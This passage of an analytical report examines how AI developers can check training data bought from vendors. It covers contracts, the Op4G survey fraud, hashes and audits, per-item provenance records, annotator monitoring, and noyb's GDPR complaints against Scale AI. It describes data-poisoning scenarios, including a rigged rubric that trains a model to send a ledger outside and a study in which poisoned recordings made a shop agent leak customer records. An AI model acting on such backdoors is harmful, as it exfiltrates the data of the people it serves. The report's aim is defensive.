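The parties can contract out of this protection, and a vendor's "as is" clause would probably remove it. The draft also leaves most remedies to national law. A duty to report serious data breaches is still undecided, and some participants consider it a security matter that belongs elsewhere.

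The draft may not cover much of the training-data trade. It excludes program code and other data whose main purpose is to perform functions when a computer processes it, which could rule out training environments. The commission's staff also understand it to exclude contracts for services performed on data, which might include labelling. Suppliers that play a "passive" role would not have to meet the standards for conformity. UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026) describes a consultation where participants discussed a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop a model. One suggestion was that this would not count as providing data, so the rules would not apply. The matter was still unsettled in August 2026.

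### Lawsuits over bad data

There appears to be no public lawsuit by an AI developer against a vendor over defective or fabricated training data. The known disputes concern other issues. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale sued Mercor for allegedly stealing trade secrets, including more than 100 confidential documents that a former executive had downloaded. The Jerusalem Post describes class actions that workers brought against Mercor over their personal data. The law firm Proskauer describes a case in which the supplier, Fastcase, sued Alexi over whether its licence allowed Alexi to use legal data in a generative AI product.

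A lack of public disputes does not show that buyers are satisfied. Scale's terms sent most disputes to private arbitration, so a claim could end without a public record. A low liability cap also gives a developer little reason to sue, and a lawsuit would reveal that its model had learned from bad data.

The closest documented case comes from market research. In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against eight people over fabricated survey data sold by two companies, Op4G and Slice. According to the indictment, senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to increase revenue by inventing responses. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that the fraud lasted until 2023 and brought in about $10 million. Staff, friends and relatives filled in surveys or recruited false participants, and often mixed the fabricated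 responses with genuine ones. At least two of those charged have pleaded guilty.

David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, bought data from Op4G in 2020 for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent later told him that some of the company's data was real, but that nobody could know how badly his dataset was tainted. Victorson's team collected all of the data again. The main findings held, with slightly different numbers, but the team still could not tell how much of the first dataset was false. Another team retracted its paper, while acknowledging that it could not conclusively infer that it had received fraudulent data. Both teams had good reason to distrust the vendor, but neither could show which responses were fake, as a claim for damages would probably require.

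### Whether contracts still deter

A contract may discourage cheating even if nobody enforces it, because a vendor caught cheating can lose future business worth more than the cap. Suppose a developer pays a vendor $8 million a year for data, and a quarter of that is profit. If the vendor expects the business to last five more years, losing this customer would cost it $10 million, five times the cap in the invented case. A vendor that cheats to save $500,000 should then expect to lose money if the chance of discovery is above 5%. Meta stopped working with Mercor after Mercor's security breach, which suggests that large customers do leave. A written promise makes leaving easier, since Appen's and Scale's terms both let a customer end the contract over a serious breach of contract that the vendor does not fix.

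The prospect of repeat business deters spam that a developer would notice in a sample. It works much less well if the chance of discovery is 1%, as it may be for a backdoor or for fake answers mixed with real ones. Op4G depended on repeat customers, yet its leaders cheated for nine years. Victorson had hired the company in 2013, liked the data and came back. Repeat business rewards a vendor for data that seems good, even if it isn't what the vendor promised. An employee finally exposed the fraud. Retraction Watch identifies her as Kristen Tripphahn, who discovered it six months after joining as chief operating officer.

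The threat of lost business also has less effect further down the supply chain. An annotator working under a borrowed name has no reputation with the developer to protect, and may not know which developer will use the work. If the vendor closes the annotator's account, the annotator can look for another account. A subcontractor unknown to the developer can lose one vendor's business and sell to another vendor. Someone who joins a vendor to plant a backdoor is not seeking repeat business. The developer can put pressure on these people only through the vendor, by making the vendor pay for what they do, which gives it a reason to check who they are.

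That pressure can backfire when the vendor finds poisoned data that the developer has missed. If the vendor would lose the customer by reporting it, and would probably face no consequences for staying silent, it has a reason to keep quiet. A contract can reduce this temptation by penalizing concealment more than disclosure. For example, it could keep the liability cap at the fee and rule out termination if the vendor reports tampering within three days of finding it, but remove the cap if the vendor conceals it.

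## Vendor audits and records of who made each item

A vendor that finds poisoned data may keep quiet for fear of losing a customer, so a careful developer wants evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill. Vendors can offer file fingerprints, digital signatures and security certificates, which are useful but prove much less than a buyer might assume.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

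A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 binary digits. If someone changes $1,450 to $1,540 in the bookkeeping solution, about half of those digits change. Nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same hash, so a matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not what happened before then.

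A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The vendor computes the signature with a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key vouched for exactly this file. That person may have been mistaken or lying, and a thief who copies the key can sign as the vendor. The malware that reached Mercor searched for secrets of this sort.

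Security certificates assess the company rather than the data it delivers. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls, such as who can log in to a database. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Only the security criteria are required. The "processing integrity" criteria, which cover whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation, are optional, so a data buyer should check that the report includes them. The report can also leave out subcontractors, including the firm whose annotators wrote the answers.

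ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews them, within a scope the company defines. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year.

These examinations make it less likely that an intruder can edit a stored rubric, but they do not cover the quality of the training examples. An accountant might confirm that a reviewer approved each of 40 sampled tasks without checking whether the approvals were correct.

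### One delivery, from typing to intake

Suppose an accountant working on the bookkeeping order has rented out their account. At 10:00 on Monday, the person using it submits a task with a rigged rubric that gives full marks only if the model sends the ledger to an outside address. A reviewer thinks this requirement is a plausible office rule and approves the task at 11:00. At 17:00, the vendor's software hashes all 2,000 files and signs a list of the hashes.

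On Tuesday the developer recomputes the hashes, and they all match. The signature is valid, and the vendor has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. These documents are all accurate, but the rubric is still rigged because the false example was added at 10:00, seven hours before the signing. The matching hashes show only that the rigged version did not change after it was signed.

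The vendor could catch more by hashing each task when the annotator submits it and again after each permitted edit. The table shows what the developer would find on Tuesday.

| When the bad rubric enters | Hash made at 17:00 | Hashes made from submission onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, the annotator types it | Matches | Match |
| 14:00, an engineer edits the approved task | Matches | Differ |
| 19:00, an intruder edits the stored delivery | Differs | Differ |

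An intruder who can rewrite the files may also be able to rewrite the list of hashes. The vendor can prevent this by sending each hash to the developer as soon as it is created. 2,000 hashes take up only 64 kilobytes. But the vendor cannot hash a task until somebody has written it.

### Records for each item

To learn what happened to an item before it was first hashed, a developer needs a record of how it was made. For the bookkeeping task, a good record would include the annotator's account, any subcontractor, the version of the instructions, the start and finish times, and the tool used. It would also note any pasted text or declared AI help, and include the reviewer's account and the text before and after each edit.

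A record of who made each item becomes useful after a problem is discovered, though it would not have exposed the rigged rubric on Tuesday. Suppose a developer finds three poisoned demonstrations among 100,000, all from an account that supplied 200. Reading the account's other 197 items at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. Without the record, the developer would have to spend nearly 17,000 hours reading the whole set, or discard it.

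The developer can also look for what the bad items have in common. If they come from several annotators but one reviewer approved them all, the reviewer is a suspect. If the only thing they share is an edit at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, an intruder is more likely.

If a model has already been trained on the items, the developer may have to go back to a copy saved before that stage of training, so the developer also needs its own log of which items were used in each run.

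A rented identity weakens all of this because the record identifies an account rather than the person using it. Suppose someone plants 200 poisoned recordings through five rented accounts, 40 in each. If the developer traces one account and deletes its work, 160 remain, and Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 to make their shop agent leak customer records. Deleting everything from an account could also discard several honest people's work, since AlgorithmWatch notes that family members sometimes share one. Payment details, device identifiers and network addresses may link accounts that one person controls, although residential proxies are meant to hide the user's network address.

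The vendor also writes the records. The managers who invented survey responses at Op4G could have invented authors and times to go with them. Sending hashes of the records to the customer each day would stop a vendor from changing old records after a complaint, but not from falsifying records before it sends the hashes.

### Provenance documents for buyers

Most provenance documents describe a dataset as a whole. The best known is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. A datasheet contains answers to set questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and maintenance. One question covers who collected the data, for example crowd workers or contractors, and how much they were paid.

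The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards for business buyers in 2024. The standards define around 20 fields, grouped under source, provenance and use. The fields include the issuer, the place and dates of origin, the method that produced the data, and the licence. Because the fields are standardised, a buyer's software can reject a dataset that lacks a licence or lists a forbidden country.

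There is little public evidence about how many paid deliveries come with either document. IBM, a member of the Alliance, reported that using the standards more than halved the time it took to clear outside datasets. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it doesn't show that the records are accurate, because a dataset with false entries would clear just as quickly.

The best figures on dataset documentation come from free datasets. In 2024 Yang, Liang and Zou studied 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Publishers evidently can document data when people will use it. A paying customer has more influence than a visitor to a free site, so a developer that insisted on a datasheet would probably get one, but the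 datasheet would still lack the per-item detail needed to trace an account.

### Proving which data went into a model

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method for checking a developer's claims about what data a model was trained on. The developer gives an outsider the training data in the order it was used, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. The outsider repeats a few short stretches of training and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. The outsider can also test how well a saved copy predicts the data that the developer claims to have just used, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. If the copy shows no such advantage, the claim is probably false.

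This requires showing the outsider everything. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could avoid that, but they are slow to produce. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger.

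Other researchers try to infer from a model alone whether it was trained on a particular text, which would help a publisher that suspects unlicensed use. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests mostly did little better than guessing for pretraining data.

All this work checks a developer's claims about what data it used, but a buyer of data needs to check the vendor's claims about what it sold. If the rigged bookkeeping task was in the training run, a perfect proof would confirm that, but the task's rubric would still be rigged. The proof could still help in a lawsuit. In the invented two-million-dollar claim, the developer could use it to show that the 150 bad demonstrations went into the damaged model, but not that they were already bad when the vendor delivered them.

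### Checking who is at the keyboard

Vendors try to make their records trustworthy by checking annotators' identities and watching them work. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company and its supplier Persona to collect selfies, identity documents, and video or audio recordings when someone signs up and "at regular intervals thereafter". The two companies can use these to measure the person's face and check their skills. Scale may also tell customers that it has confirmed someone's identity.

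A face check detects a stranger using a stolen document. It works less well when the real owner is renting out the account, because the owner can take the selfie and hand the account back to the renter. Repeated checks make renting less convenient, since the owner has to stay available. Some evidence suggests that Scale's combined checks have an effect. An American student in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had begun banning "significantly more people", which fits the Kenyan organiser Mugo's complaint about blocked accounts.

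Searching a database of many people's faces is one of the more effective identity checks, and the most direct way to discover that one person has opened several accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, forbids platforms from using such a search to establish who a worker is. It allows them to compare a worker's face with a picture the worker supplied earlier.

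Screen monitoring can catch an annotator using a chatbot, which an identity check cannot. According to Popular AI, Outlier's August 2026 notice covers a tool that takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. It does not record sound, the webcam or keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. If an annotator has a chatbot open for 15 seconds per task, each use has roughly a one-in-four chance of appearing in a screenshot, so someone who does this on 20 tasks has only about a 0.3% chance of never being caught. The tool would not capture a chatbot open on the annotator's phone.

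The pictures add very little evidence against a deliberate poisoner, because they show a person typing a demonstration into the proper window, and the developer already has the demonstration. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation, and video after 90 days, with some exceptions. Nearly all of this evidence would be gone in the hypothetical lawsuit, where the backdoor came to light after a year. Scale may keep identity data longer, for up to two years after a person last used the service.

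Monitoring can harm honest workers. The captures can include private messages and other people's information. Under the notice, Scale can suspend an account or withhold pay after an automated detection, in severe cases based on one picture. If 10,000 people worked eight hours a day and the software took one picture per person per minute, it would take 4.8 million pictures a day. If it wrongly flagged one picture in 100,000, it would raise 48 false alarms a day.

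Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that 53% of surveyed online platform workers face screenshots or keystroke logging, and that the practice is much rarer among those over 50. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based on Reddit posts and interviews in several industries, describes employees using technical tricks to get around monitoring software. A vendor that catches only workers who don't know these tricks may overestimate how honest the rest are.

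Vendors' own time limits and pay rules can also encourage the shortcuts that vendors then have to police. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) describes Outlier workers competing for tasks with time limits of about 20 minutes, after which pay fell by half. Waiting for tasks was unpaid. Clara, a former worker, said she finished each task as fast as possible so that others would not take the next one. Longer limits might reduce shortcuts without surveillance, though they would raise the price of each item.

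### noyb's complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator, and the French, Italian and Dutch regulators received one each. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses Scale of collecting "huge amounts of personal data" and forcing workers to undergo invasive biometric checks to earn money. It argues that this clearly violates the workers' right to data protection.

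In *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Rijo (2026) explains that each complaint represents one worker. The complaints concern trackers on workers' devices, repeated checks by Persona and Scale's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four regulators could reach different decisions.

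The most concrete evidence concerns the trackers. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, the Dutch complaint includes a record of one worker's network traffic from May 22, 2026, with connections to services including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, which makes replays of what people do on a website. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. A traffic record is good evidence that a browser contacted these services, but weaker evidence of what they did with the data. A report by noyb's research partners, based partly on 35 interviews, identified 16 trackers, while Reuters found as many as 19 in the filings.

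Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters. It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. Regulators had not ruled by early November.

Scale's appeal to consent is hard to reconcile with its own documents. Scale explicitly relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent in its screen-monitoring notice, and gives the same basis for identity checks in its 2025 privacy policy. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone do not permit a company to use biometric data to identify someone, but explicit consent can. Scale may ask for that consent separately, but a regulator would still have to decide whether people consent freely when they can lose work by refusing.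 The privacy policy mentions an alternative to the face check "under certain circumstances".

The disputed tools also differ in how much they help a data buyer. Periodic face checks give some evidence of who did the work, and a replay of the typing could give more. A LinkedIn advertising tracker gives none. Popular AI writes that the trackers allegedly send out page details, and noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asks why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on. A developer that hides its projects behind code names might object as strongly as noyb does. Regulators could therefore ban the advertising trackers without weakening data integrity. A ruling against the face checks would matter more, and perhaps beyond Europe, since *Data Laws at Work* (2025) notes that lawmakers elsewhere often look to EU rules on workers' data.

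### What an auditor needs to see

A contract can grant a right to audit without settling how much the auditor may see. To confirm that an accountant wrote a rubric, an auditor needs the accountant's name, qualifications, login history and perhaps screen recordings. The accountant has good reason not to want these copied to another company. The hackers who claimed to have Mercor's data said it included such records, so the evidence a vendor collects to protect its customers can also become a target for hackers.

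Customers want secrecy as well. A screen recording from one project shows that customer's instructions, and the same annotator may have worked for a competitor the day before. Platforms use code names and often make workers sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Tech Policy Press. It also cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret US military unit through the vendor Appen. This secrecy also keeps annotators from warning the customer when they see colleagues cheating.

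An independent auditor could see the records of several customers and report only the conclusions to each. Each annotator would have the same code number in every delivery, so a developer could remove everything from one account without learning the annotator's name. For each number, the vendor would give the developer a hash of the identity record combined with a random number, so that nobody could find the name by guessing. If a problem came up, the auditor could open the record and check it against the hash. This would reveal any later changes to the record, but the auditor would still depend on whatever information the vendor collected at the start.

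The auditor could test that directly by picking 50 recent items at random from different accounts and asking each author, on a video call, to explain the solution and do a similar task. An owner who had rented out the account would struggle, at least in a specialist field. If 10% of accounts were used by someone other than their owner, the sample would almost certainly include one. At 1%, the chance would be about 40%. The vendor would have to pay people for their time and make the calls within days, before honest annotators forgot what they had written. The calls wouldn't catch someone who had planted a poisoned example under their own name, because they could easily explain it.
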